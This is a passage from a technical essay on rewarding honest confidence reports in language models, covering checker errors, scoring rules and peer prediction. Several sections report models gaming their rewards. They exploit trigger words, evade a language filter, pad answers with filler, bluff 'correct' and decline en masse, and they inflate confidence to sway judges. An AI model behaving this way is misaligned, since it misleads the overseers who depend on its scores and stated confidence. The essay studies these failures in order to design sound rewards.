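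Calibration was worse on problems that the model mostly failed, where the checker gave answers an average probability of 0.28 but only 17% were correct. Training on these problems alone, with extra credit for partly correct solutions, gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key. This difference could be due to chance. The checker was also overconfident about code, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the formula on 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

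All the training results come from one small model, tested only on mathematics, with a single run per reward. The checker is about fifteen times larger than that model, so part of the benefit may come from training a weak model on a stronger model's judgments.

Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train the model to state its own confidence. To do that, a developer could replace the truth with the checker's probability r and set the reward to rS(q, 1) + (1 - r)S(q, 0). The model's best report is then the average of r over claims that look alike to the model. This average can differ from p even if the checker is perfectly calibrated. For example, a checker that gives 0.75 to all of the hundred biography claims is calibrated, but training with its scores would lead the model to write 0.75 for every one.

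The example checker shows the same effect. Of the claims it accepts, 93% are true, compared with 27% of those it rejects. If it outputs these probabilities instead of its verdicts, it is calibrated. The best reports for beliefs of 0.95 and 0.45 then become 0.84 and 0.61, which are closer together than the 0.865 and 0.515 under raw verdicts. The average report is right, but the reports separate likely claims from unlikely ones less well.

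A calibrated checker elicits honest reports if it has all the model's information about the claim, because its probabilities then average p whenever the model's belief is p. A large checker may come close to this when it judges a much smaller model, but it is unlikely to when the model is better informed. In that case the developer can apply the surrogate correction to the checker's probabilities, by subtracting the average r for false claims and dividing by the difference between the averages for true and false claims. For the example checker, this turns 0.93 and 0.27 back into the corrected labels 1.14 and -0.29. The correction needs the same expert labels as before, and it fails in the same way when the checker's errors depend on the claim.

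## When the model can influence its own grade

The corrections in the previous section take the claims as given and determine only which confidence scores best. But a model also chooses its claims and their wording, and a checker that reads the whole answer may see the stated confidence too. A strategic model can therefore raise its score by making false claims that the checker accepts, adding easy claims that do not answer the question, or stating a confidence that influences the verdict.

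### False claims that the checker accepts

Suppose the example checker accepts 95% of false claims that contain an exact date and 16% of other false claims. If exact dates appear in 5% of the false claims that the developer tests, the measured false-acceptance rate is 0.2. The developer puts this rate into the surrogate score, along with f- = 0.1. For a false claim with an exact date, the corrected label v then averages

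(0.95 - 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.07

and the best report is 1, which means full confidence in a falsehood.

The reward also encourages the model to make such claims. At q = 1, the corrected RLCR reward, 2qv - q², averages 2 × 1.07 - 1 = 1.14 for the false claim and only 1 for a true one. Without the correction, the false claim still gets the higher reward, averaging 0.95² = 0.90 against 0.9² = 0.81 when q equals each claim's average label.

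In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how errors that a model can learn to trigger affect training. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Without the faults, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true of faults that rejected correct answers, even one that rejected every answer in English. To get around that fault, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

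Training suffered lasting damage when a faulty checker accepted wrong answers. In one run, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and learning stalled. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a perfect checker.

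The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-acceptance rate but made the results worse, probably because the errors now pushed the model in a single direction. With trigger phrases, the damage depended on how often the model already used the phrase and on whether its answers with the phrase were better or worse than average. A phrase that went with worse answers led to collapse if it was common, but the model stopped using it if it was rare.

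Using a perfect checker at one training step in ten was enough to restore most of the accuracy in the runs that had stalled, but the run that had collapsed needed it at half the steps. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Using a perfect checker for one label in ten would not be enough for a confidence reward. If the faulty checker supplies the other labels and accepts everything that contains the trigger, a model that believes a claim with probability p should expect an average label of 0.9 + 0.1p when it includes the trigger. Its best report for a belief of 0.5 is then 0.95. Even if the perfect checker supplies half the labels, the best report is 0.75.

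*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that these errors were artificial. Naturally occurring faults have had mixed effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same short phrase because a model judge accepted it, even though it contained no answer. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. But in a study of programming tests that passed some faulty programs, the reward during training rose too high while accuracy on new problems stayed about the same. A model has to find an error before exploiting it, and a test on a fixed set of outputs may not reveal whether the model will.

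Developers can look for such errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a program that generates many wrong answers and records which ones a checker accepts. A faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of them because it looked for the right number anywhere before the final answer. A stricter version accepted none. Checkers of code and of commands to other software gave similar results. These percentages depend on which wrong answers the program generates, and a model may find others that a checker accepts. The method also suits fixed rules better than model judges, which have no single line of code to repair.

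### True claims that do not answer the question

A model can also gain by adding true claims that are easy to verify. FactGRPO is one of five methods for training factual accuracy that Amatya and colleagues reproduced in October 2026. The main part of its reward is

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that VeriScore accepts. An answer with ten claims, five of them accepted, scores 5/11 = 0.45. Adding ten obvious truths raises this to 15/21 = 0.71, whatever their subject. A separate term for relevance adds at most 0.1.

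For example, a model trained without the relevance term had to write a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do, and the answer scored 0.93 on the main term. Amatya and colleagues found such filler (supported but irrelevant claims) in 36% of the biographies by the model trained with the full reward. Biographies with more filler received higher rewards.

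This is good evidence that the reward favors filler, but not that training taught the model to produce it. Other methods that led to long answers had filler in up to 46% of biographies, so 36% is at the low end. The reproduction also used only about a tenth of the original training. The true shares are probably lower, because a language model judged relevance and human annotators confirmed only 55% of the claims it called irrelevant.

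A model can raise its average confidence reward without dishonesty by adding filler. For the hundred biography claims, honest reports have an average Brier reward of -0.128. If the model adds a hundred truisms and honestly reports 0.99 for each, the average rises to -0.069. The model is still perfectly calibrated, but the reader learns nothing more about the botanist.

Developers can count only relevant claims, but they then need a second checker to judge relevance, and that checker also makes errors. When training confidence, they can instead compare outputs that make identical claims, as Liu and Wang did, so that adding claims brings no advantage. They can also set the questions themselves, such as where the botanist studied and how he died, and score one claim per question.

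### When training teaches a model to bluff

Some rewards give a fixed number of points for a response that avoids the risk of being wrong. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 point for declining to answer and -1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being correct averages 3p - 1 points, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. In the fifth, which followed the published method most closely, it almost never declined.

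The published KnowRL model shows how a model can appear to improve by declining questions. On 500 factual questions, its accuracy score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% while its number of correct answers fell from nine to two, because the score excluded the questions it declined, which were 93% of the total.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when a guaranteed reward leads a model to bluff. In one task, the model reads a computer program and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail. It earns r if the program fails on that input and nothing otherwise. Saying "correct" always earns b because nothing checks that answer, so the model can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still earn b.

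An honest attempt pays better on average when

success rate × r / b > 1

With a success rate of 0.7 and b = 1, r has to be more than 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov varied this ratio in code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as the model giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time.

Runs that started slightly below 1 sometimes recovered. Practice raises the success rate, so honest attempts may become worthwhile before bluffing replaces them. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better attempts earned no more reward. In nine pairs of runs that started below 1, five of the runs with real checking stayed mostly honest, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine control runs collapsed.

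Raising the reward for "buggy" works only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a high reward and reducing it once the success rate had risen worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest, whereas using the lower reward from the start reduced the same model's honesty to between 4% and 15%.

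The collapsed models still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on logic puzzles. After the collapse, the model gave nearly all the puzzles the same answer, but the classifier still ranked pairs containing one puzzle of each kind correctly 92% to 99% of the time. These were small models on artificial tasks, but the result suggests that a bad reward can change a model's reports while leaving its beliefs largely intact.

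Fact-checking can create the same incentive, depending on how it treats claims without evidence. Under the NewsBench rule, a claim too vague for any evidence to contradict is certain to pass, so a model that states it with a confidence of 1 earns the full RLCR reward. VeriScore's rule removes this guaranteed reward, but it also rejects true claims that lack evidence.

### Checkers that react to confidence

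A model judge may accept a claim more readily if it sounds certain. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which judges checked answers to factual questions against reference answers. The researchers added phrases of certainty or doubt without changing the factual content. The table shows how often two Llama 3 judges accepted answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
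|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | plain | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | certain | 90.1% | 38.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | doubtful | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| 70 billion parameters | plain | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | certain | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| 70 billion parameters | doubtful | 91.8% | 23.8% |

Doubtful wording lowered acceptance a lot with the smaller judge and a little with the larger one. Human judges did not react to it. Phrases of certainty also slightly lowered acceptance, so a model trained against these judges would gain most by leaving out its doubts without emphasising its certainty.

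Newer studies still find that an answer's wording affects how models judge it. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models that graded job interviews gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61. Three methods for reducing the bias worked better on some models than on others. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of questions about African-language content, found that assertive framing raised models' endorsement of an answer by about 29 percentage points. The increase was roughly the same for true and false answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that an answer's tone and the authorities it cites still change the verdicts of judge models from 2026.

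A judge can be misled even when it has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that another program had copied all 200 rows correctly, but gave the program a failing grade after reading a false warning from a supposed expert. All these experiments varied words, and a bare number such as "0.9" beside a claim may affect a judge differently.

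### Scoring rules when the report affects the label

Suppose the checker sees the stated confidence q and accepts one particular claim with probability

a(q) = 0.4 + 0.3q

The grader accepts the claim 40% of the time if the model states a confidence of 0 and 70% of the time if it states 1, and the rate rises linearly in between. A stated confidence q is self-consistent if it equals the acceptance probability it produces. Here that means q = 0.4 + 0.3q, which gives q of about 0.57.

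The Brier score favours a different report. Its expected value is

E(q) = -(q - a(q))² - a(q)(1 - a(q))

E(q) = -0.4 + 0.5q - 0.4q²

which is highest at q = 0.625. The checker then accepts the claim 58.75% of the time, so the report is slightly too high. The model gains because a higher acceptance probability makes the label easier to predict.

Adding a point for correctness, as RLCR does, makes the distortion much larger. The expected reward becomes 0.8q - 0.4q², which is highest at q = 1, so the model claims certainty even though the checker accepts the claim only 70% of the time. The table shows the results when the checker reacts less strongly, with smaller numbers in place of 0.3.

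| Effect of q on acceptance | Self-consistent report | Best under Brier | Best under correctness + Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

If s is the number in the first column, the self-consistent report is 0.4/(1 - s), while the best report with the correctness reward is 0.4/(1 - 2s). With that reward, the model reports as if the checker reacted twice as strongly as it does. Even the self-consistent report only predicts the checker's label, which may differ from the truth.

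Under the Brier score, a small move away from the self-consistent report barely reduces accuracy, because the squared gap is flat at its minimum. But the move still changes the second term, a(1 - a), unless a is exactly one half. The two reports coincide in the row for 0.2 because a is one half there. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for smooth scoring rules and a randomly chosen smooth relationship between report and outcome, the two reports coincide with probability zero, leaving aside reports at the very ends of the scale.

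The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the best report differs from the resulting acceptance probability by at most s times the report's distance from one half. In the example, this bound is 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, which equals the gap between the report of 0.625 and the acceptance probability of 0.5875.

With only two outcomes, a developer who knows a limit on s can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules based on exponential functions, in which the penalty for the same small misreport varies greatly along the scale. For s = 0.3 and an error of at most 0.01, the penalty for a small misreport near two thirds must be about 150 times as large as for one near one half. A model trained with such a rule would learn to be accurate mainly where the penalty is large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule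 with this kind of guarantee has the same weakness.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the report has only a small influence on the outcome, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. This matters when a checker labels claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable and the model has to give a probability for each label. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

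Even if the rule cannot avoid the problem, the training procedure can. Oesterheld and colleagues show that reports become self-consistent if each round of training treats the outcome probabilities as fixed. Suppose the model in the example starts by reporting 0.9. The checker accepts 67% of claims reported at 0.9, so the next round trains the model to report 0.67. Later rounds give 0.60 and 0.58, and the reports settle at 0.57. If the checker reads each sampled report before marking it, ordinary reinforcement learning instead gives more reward to reports that lead to better labels.

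Competition between forecasters can have a similar effect. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers forecasters who advise on a decision and can steer it towards an option with a more predictable result. Hudson subtracts the others' average score from each forecaster's own. Steering then brings no benefit, because a more predictable result raises everyone's score equally. In a simple simulation, training this way also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

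The subtraction works in the checker example too. Suppose two copies of the model report on the same claim, and the checker reacts to their average. If each copy earns its own Brier score minus the other's, both do best by reporting 0.57. Any reward for correctness that the copies share also cancels out.

### Hiding the confidence from the checker

A simpler approach is to remove the stated confidence before the checker sees the claim. The confidence then cannot affect the label, so the usual proof for proper scoring rules applies again, and the best report is the probability that the checker accepts the claim. RLCR's main experiment already worked this way, because its checking program compared only the answer with a reference.

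The developer also has to choose which claims to check without looking at the model's stated confidence. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail when a forecast affects the conditions under which it is scored, even if it has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose a developer saves money by checking only claims with a stated confidence above 0.5, and gives the rest a reward of zero. If the model's belief in a claim is 0.7, an honest report has an expected reward of -0.21 under the Brier score, so the model does better by reporting 0.5, which avoids the check and earns zero.

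Even if the model's confidence number is hidden from the grader, the wording of the answer still conveys confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) draws on a meta-analysis that assigns average probabilities to 35 common expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "definite". A model that writes "he definitely studied in Leipzig" gives the grader much the same signal as a stated 0.99. If the grader accepts confident wording more often, training can make the answers sound more certain while the hidden number accurately predicts the inflated acceptance rate.

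A developer can have another program rewrite every claim in neutral language before the grader checks it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a model trained against a judge of reasoning steps, in which 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once the researchers rephrased the model's answers. This suggests that rewriting can remove a substantial part of the benefit of style. But it can also change the claim. "He may have studied in Leipzig" is weaker than "he studied in Leipzig", so if the program deletes "may", the grader scores a claim the model did not make.

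The checker's instructions and evidence also matter. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), model judges checked false answers based on reports from software tools. For three kinds of error, the judges accepted the same false answer in all 90 trials when the tool's report was worded misleadingly, and in none when it was worded clearly. In another test on 46 false answers, asking the judges whether an answer was correct, instead of whether the report supported it, did not help by itself. Supplying the missing facts helped somewhat, and making both changes eliminated false acceptances.

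Even when the number is hidden and the wording is neutral, a model can still choose a false claim that the checker accepts for its content, such as the botanist's misprinted birth year. The developer can penalise such claims through random audits with trusted labels, but how much work this takes depends on how often the developer has to check.

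## Peer prediction: scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction scores a report without labels, by its statistical relation to other respondents' reports. Economists and computer scientists developed it for product reviews, peer grading and surveys, where nobody can look up the right answer. For the botanist's biography, several reviewers (people or language models) would each judge the same claims, and a program would calculate each reviewer's reward from the others' judgements.

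### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest version, output agreement, gives a reviewer one point for agreeing with another reviewer. Suppose 90% of the claims in such biographies are true, and each reviewer independently finds evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. One reviewer finds evidence that the botanist did not study in Leipzig. The claim is still more likely true than false, with probability

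0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

A second reviewer will therefore say "true" with probability

0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.62

if that reviewer is honest. The first reviewer wins the point 62% of the time by saying "true" and only 38% of the time by saying "false", so suppressing the evidence pays better. Reviewers who all reason this way will say "true" about every claim.

### Scoring the forecast behind a report

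Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a remedy and named it peer prediction. The reviewer still says only "true" or "false". The designer turns this answer into a forecast of what a second reviewer will say, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, the forecast probability that the second reviewer will say "true" is 0.78 if the first says "true" and 0.62 if the first says "false". The table shows the Brier rewards.

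| First reviewer's answer | Forecast | Reward if the second says "true" | Reward if the second says "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | 0.78 | -0.05 | -0.61 |
| "false" | 0.62 | -0.15 | -0.38 |

A reviewer with evidence against the claim expects the second reviewer to say "true" with probability 0.62. Saying "false" submits that forecast and earns -0.237 on average, while saying "true" submits a forecast that is too high and earns -0.265. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant leaves the rule proper, so the designer can make them large enough to outweigh the effort of looking for evidence.

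This works only if the designer knows how often claims are true and how accurate reviewers are, and the reviewers hold the same beliefs. Suppose a reviewer thinks only half of such claims are true and finds evidence for this one. The reviewer then believes the claim with probability 0.8 and expects the second reviewer to say "true" with probability 0.68. That is closer to 0.62 than to 0.78, so the reviewer expects a higher score for answering "false".

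Different evidence must also lead to different forecasts of the second reviewer's answer, and the second reviewer must be honest. Under these conditions, truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

Miller and colleagues also warn about reviewers who have separate information about what the second reviewer will say, and compare them to "yes men" who tell the boss what the boss already thinks. A reviewer who knows that the second reviewer relies on the misprinted encyclopedia scores higher by accepting "born in 1812", even with good evidence for 1821.

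The designer can try to estimate the prior from past ratings. Lu, Xu and colleagues write in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that the need for this prior has been a major obstacle to using the method in practice. Researchers have mostly avoided needing the prior by using many similar tasks to learn how reports are related, or by asking respondents to forecast one another's answers, as the Bayesian truth serum does.

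### When everyone says "true"

Truth-telling is one equilibrium, and everyone always saying "true" is another. If the second reviewer always says "true", the first scores -0.05 by saying "true" and -0.15 by saying "false", whatever the evidence. Answers in this second equilibrium are uninformative because they don't depend on the evidence, but they score much better than honest answers. Honest reviewers disagree on 32% of claims and score -0.19 on average.

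Changing the scoring rule does not solve this problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that peer prediction always has an uninformative equilibrium. When two reviewers each answer a single yes-or-no question, one such equilibrium always gives a higher reward than honesty. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modified version of the original method in which honesty gives a higher reward than any other equilibrium, but the designer still needs the full prior.

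A minority of uninformative reviewers can remove the incentive for honesty. In the example, suppose some of the other reviewers always say "true". A reviewer with evidence against the claim then expects the second reviewer to say "true" more than 62% of the time. Once more than about 22% of the group always says "true", that expectation passes 70%, halfway between the two forecasts, and saying "true" earns a higher expected score.

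The same threshold applies to a model trained against copies of itself. If it starts out suppressing evidence of falsehood more than 22% of the time, training makes it do so more often.

### Subtracting the agreement on unrelated claims

With several claims, a designer can distinguish agreement based on evidence from agreement that reviewers would reach without looking at it. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards agreement on the same claim and subtracts agreement across different claims. In the simplest case, two reviewers both judge claim A, the first also judges claim B, and the second also judges claim C. Each gains a point if they agree on A and loses a point if the first reviewer's answer on B matches the second's answer on C. The reviewers do not know which claims will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

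If everyone says "true", the gain and the loss cancel and the reward is zero. Honest reviewers in the example each say "true" for 74% of claims. They agree on the same claim with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on unrelated claims with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. Their average reward is the difference, about 0.065.

The reviewer with evidence against the Leipzig claim now has a reason to say "false". An answer's score is its rate of agreement with the second reviewer on the shared claim, minus its rate of agreement with answers on unrelated claims. Saying "true" would match the second reviewer 62% of the time but would match 74% of the answers on unrelated claims, for an expected score of −0.12. Saying "false" would match 38% and 26%, for an expected score of 0.12.

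The designer does not need to know the prior or the reviewers' accuracy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if some reviewers are more accurate than others. They also show that such work is essentially the only equilibrium if each claim has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted reviewer who is honest and right more than half the time. The designer does not need to know who the trusted reviewers are.

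However, a small chance that another reviewer is honest gives only a small incentive to be honest. If 1% of the other reviewers are honest and the rest always say "true", honesty earns an average of 0.00065 more per claim than always saying "true". The designer may have to scale up the rewards a great deal to make the work of honest reviewing worthwhile.

The method has to change when there are more than two possible answers, such as "supported", "unverifiable" and "contradicted". Simple agreement works if one reviewer's evidence for an answer makes every other answer less likely from the second reviewer. Neighbouring answers often break this condition. If "unverifiable" from one reviewer makes "contradicted" more likely from another, both can score higher by always writing "contradicted" instead of "unverifiable".

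Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

The correlated agreement method gives a point for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than by chance. The designer needs to know which pairs these are, but not how strongly the answers are related, and can learn the pairs from the reports if there are many tasks. No strategy scores higher than honesty, and strategies that ignore the evidence score strictly lower. The guarantee is slightly weaker because some dishonest strategies that use the evidence may score the same as honesty. For example, if two answers are related to all the others in the same way, reviewers can swap them without lowering their scores.

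### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a general reason why such methods work. They pay each reviewer for the mutual information between their answers and another reviewer's, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about the other. Shannon's version adds up

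P(r, s) × ln[P(r, s) / (P(r)P(s))]

over all pairs of answers r and s. It is zero if the two reviewers' answers are statistically independent.

A reviewer who distorts the evidence before reporting it can only lose information. Honest reporting therefore scores at least as high as any other strategy, whatever strategies the other reviewers use. The designer has to estimate the probabilities from the reports, so the proof assumes a very large number of questions.

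Kong and Schoenebeck show that the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward is closely related to another measure of information, which adds up the absolute differences between P(r, s) and P(r)P(s). In the example, both reviewers say "true" about 58% of claims, both say "false" about 10%, and each kind of disagreement occurs on 16%. The sum is

|0.58 - 0.5476| + 2 × |0.16 - 0.1924| + |0.10 - 0.0676| = 0.13

which is twice the average reward of 0.065. If one reviewer changes half of their "false" answers to "true", both quantities fall by half.

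If every reviewer says "false" when the evidence supports a claim and "true" when it does not, the swap loses no information, and their answers are as closely related as honest ones would be. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a truthful method cannot score honest answers strictly higher than swapped ones unless the designer knows something about the prior.

A more serious problem for fact-checking is that two reviewers can share information that isn't about whether a claim is true. Suppose one claim in five contains an exact date, and all reviewers say "false" about those claims and "true" about the rest. Two reviewers then always agree about the same claim and agree 68% of the time about unrelated claims, so their reward is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, about five times the reward for honest reporting.

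The proofs rule this out by assuming that only the evidence distinguishes the claims. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that multi-task methods treat the tasks as independent draws from the same distribution. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating on an unintended signal may earn a higher score than honesty, and cite a proposal to check some reports against the truth.

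Reviewers can coordinate this way without planning to. If they all consult the encyclopedia with the misprinted birth year, they will all report that the botanist was born in 1812 and earn a reward for agreeing.

### From a signal to a probability

So far the reviewers have reported only which way their evidence points, called their signal, but a confidence report is a probability. In the example, an honest reviewer should state 0.97 after finding evidence for a claim and 0.69 after finding evidence against it. A designer who knows the prior and the reviewers' accuracy can calculate these probabilities from the signals. Otherwise, the method has to elicit the probabilities directly.

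Scoring a stated probability directly against the second reviewer's answer rewards a report that differs from the belief. The second reviewer acts as a checker with f+ = 0.2 and f- = 0.2, so the best report for a belief of 0.69 is the probability that the second reviewer accepts, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.62. The surrogate score would make 0.69 the best report again, but it requires the second reviewer's error rates.

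### The dominant truth serum

Liu and Chen estimate these rates from the reports. In their dominant truth serum, three reviewers judge each claim. To score one reviewer, the method uses another's report on the same claim as the noisy label and applies the surrogate score. It estimates the label's error rates from the other reviewers' agreement, using the equations described earlier for three checkers. The estimate doesn't use the reviewer's own reports, so they can't influence the correction.

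Honesty is "dominant" in the sense that it is the best strategy whatever strategies the others use, provided that each of them applies the same strategy to every claim. The proof also requires many reviewers and claims, and errors that are independent given the truth. If everyone always says "true", the estimated error rates give J = 0 and every report scores zero. If all the others reverse their answers, J is -0.6, and dividing by this negative number corrects for the reversal.

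If the other reviewers also report probabilities, the method draws a yes-or-no label at random, so a report of 0.69 produces "true" 69% of the time. In the example, this loses much of the information, because honest reports are always either 0.69 or 0.97. The label is "true" for 92% of true claims and 75% of false ones, so J falls from 0.6 to 0.17, and the gap between the corrected scores for the two labels becomes about 3.6 times as large.

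As with the three checkers, the method needs one bit of outside information: whether most of the claims are true. Without it, the method can't distinguish honest reviewers in a world where 90% of claims are true from reviewers who reverse every answer in a world where 10% are true.

A few trusted labels can be enough to determine this bit. If 90% of claims are true, the majority answer among eleven randomly chosen trusted labels will be wrong about three times in 10,000. When the share is close to half, it takes far more labels, and Liu and Chen suggest adding claims with known answers to shift the balance.

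The requirement that reviewers use the same strategy for every claim is harder to meet. Suppose the other reviewers are honest about famous people but always say "false" about obscure ones, and claims about each group make up half of the true claims and half of the false ones. The average error rates are then f+ = 0.1 and f- = 0.6, so J = 0.3. Even with exact estimates of these averages, the corrected label for an obscure claim would always be -0.33, and the best report would be 0 whatever the evidence. For claims about famous people, the best report would be 1 for any belief above one third.

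Liu and Chen prove that no method based only on reports can make honesty strictly dominant when strategies vary in this way. Two reviewers may have opposite evidence but face the same reports from everyone else. The reward depends only on the reports, so the same answer is best for both, and one of them has to lie to give it. Liu and Chen consider a constant strategy a reasonable assumption when each reviewer judges only a few claims. That assumption is less plausible for a language model that judges thousands of claims and treats them differently depending on their subject or wording.

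### Tests on human data

Liu and Chen tested the method on seven existing sets of human answers to yes-or-no questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. For each participant, they compared the score calculated without the correct answers with the Brier score calculated with them. The mean squared difference was between 0.002 and 0.02, or a typical error of 0.04 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

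The estimated error rates were less reliable. The table compares them with the real ones for four of the seven sets.

| Questions | Real f+ | Estimated f+ | Real f- | Estimated f- | Real J | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| General knowledge | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
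| Art prices | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

No estimate was above the real rate in any of the seven sets. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, as they did for the three checkers. Liu and Chen say the estimates worked reasonably well except for skin lesions, but the general-knowledge result would also be a problem for eliciting confidence, because the estimated J was 0.34 even though the answers carried almost no information about the truth. With these estimates in the surrogate score, the best report would always be between 0.41 and 0.59, even for a participant who was certain of the answer.

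They also used data from a forecasting competition in which over 1,000 people predicted more than 100 geopolitical events over six months. The scores calculated without the outcomes were close to the participants' actual Brier scores.

Peer scores can also identify good forecasters. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* tested five kinds of peer score, including surrogate scores and correlated agreement, on 14 sets of human forecasts. For each event, the researchers combined the forecasts of the people with the highest peer scores (the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was more). The combined forecasts were more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, with no significant difference between the five kinds of score.

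These studies applied the scores to forecasts people had already made. They are good evidence that peer scores can measure accuracy when people are not trying to exploit them, but they do not test whether paying people by these scores makes them honest. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that how well such scores track quality after the fact deserves study in its own right.

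### Whether learners reach the honest equilibrium

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that it is stable once everyone is honest. A proof that it is the highest-scoring equilibrium also shows that the group could not score higher by settling on another. Neither proof shows that people or models will become honest if they start out behaving differently.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Liu and Chen cite one in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. Shnayder and colleagues consider this experiment compelling, but also mention a study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Participants in that study had many possible answers to choose from, which made it harder to coordinate on one.

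They also describe simulations of learning agents based on replicator dynamics, equations that describe both natural selection and training by group comparison. Honesty was significantly more stable under methods that rewarded it more than other strategies.

In the running example, suppose each of the other reviewers either is honest or always says "true". Under the original method, honesty earns a higher reward only when at least 78% of them are honest, whereas under the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward it does so if any of them are.

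But the advantage may be too small for a learner to detect. When all the other reviewers are honest, the average reward for honesty reaches twice its standard error after about 430 claims. When only 10% are honest and the rest always say "true", this takes about 37,000 claims.

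## The Bayesian truth serum

The peer-prediction methods described so far need either a known prior or many similar claims. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, needs neither and can score answers to a single question. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

### The score

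For each possible answer k, let c_k be the share of respondents who give it and g_k the group's average forecast of that share. The average is geometric, which means averaging the logarithms. Let w_k be one respondent's own forecast. If this respondent gives answer k, the score is

ln(c_k / g_k) + α × [sum over all answers j of c_j ln(w_j / c_j)]

The first part, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than forecast. The second part, the prediction score, is a proper score for the forecast. It is zero if the forecast matches the actual shares and negative otherwise. The weight α is usually 1.

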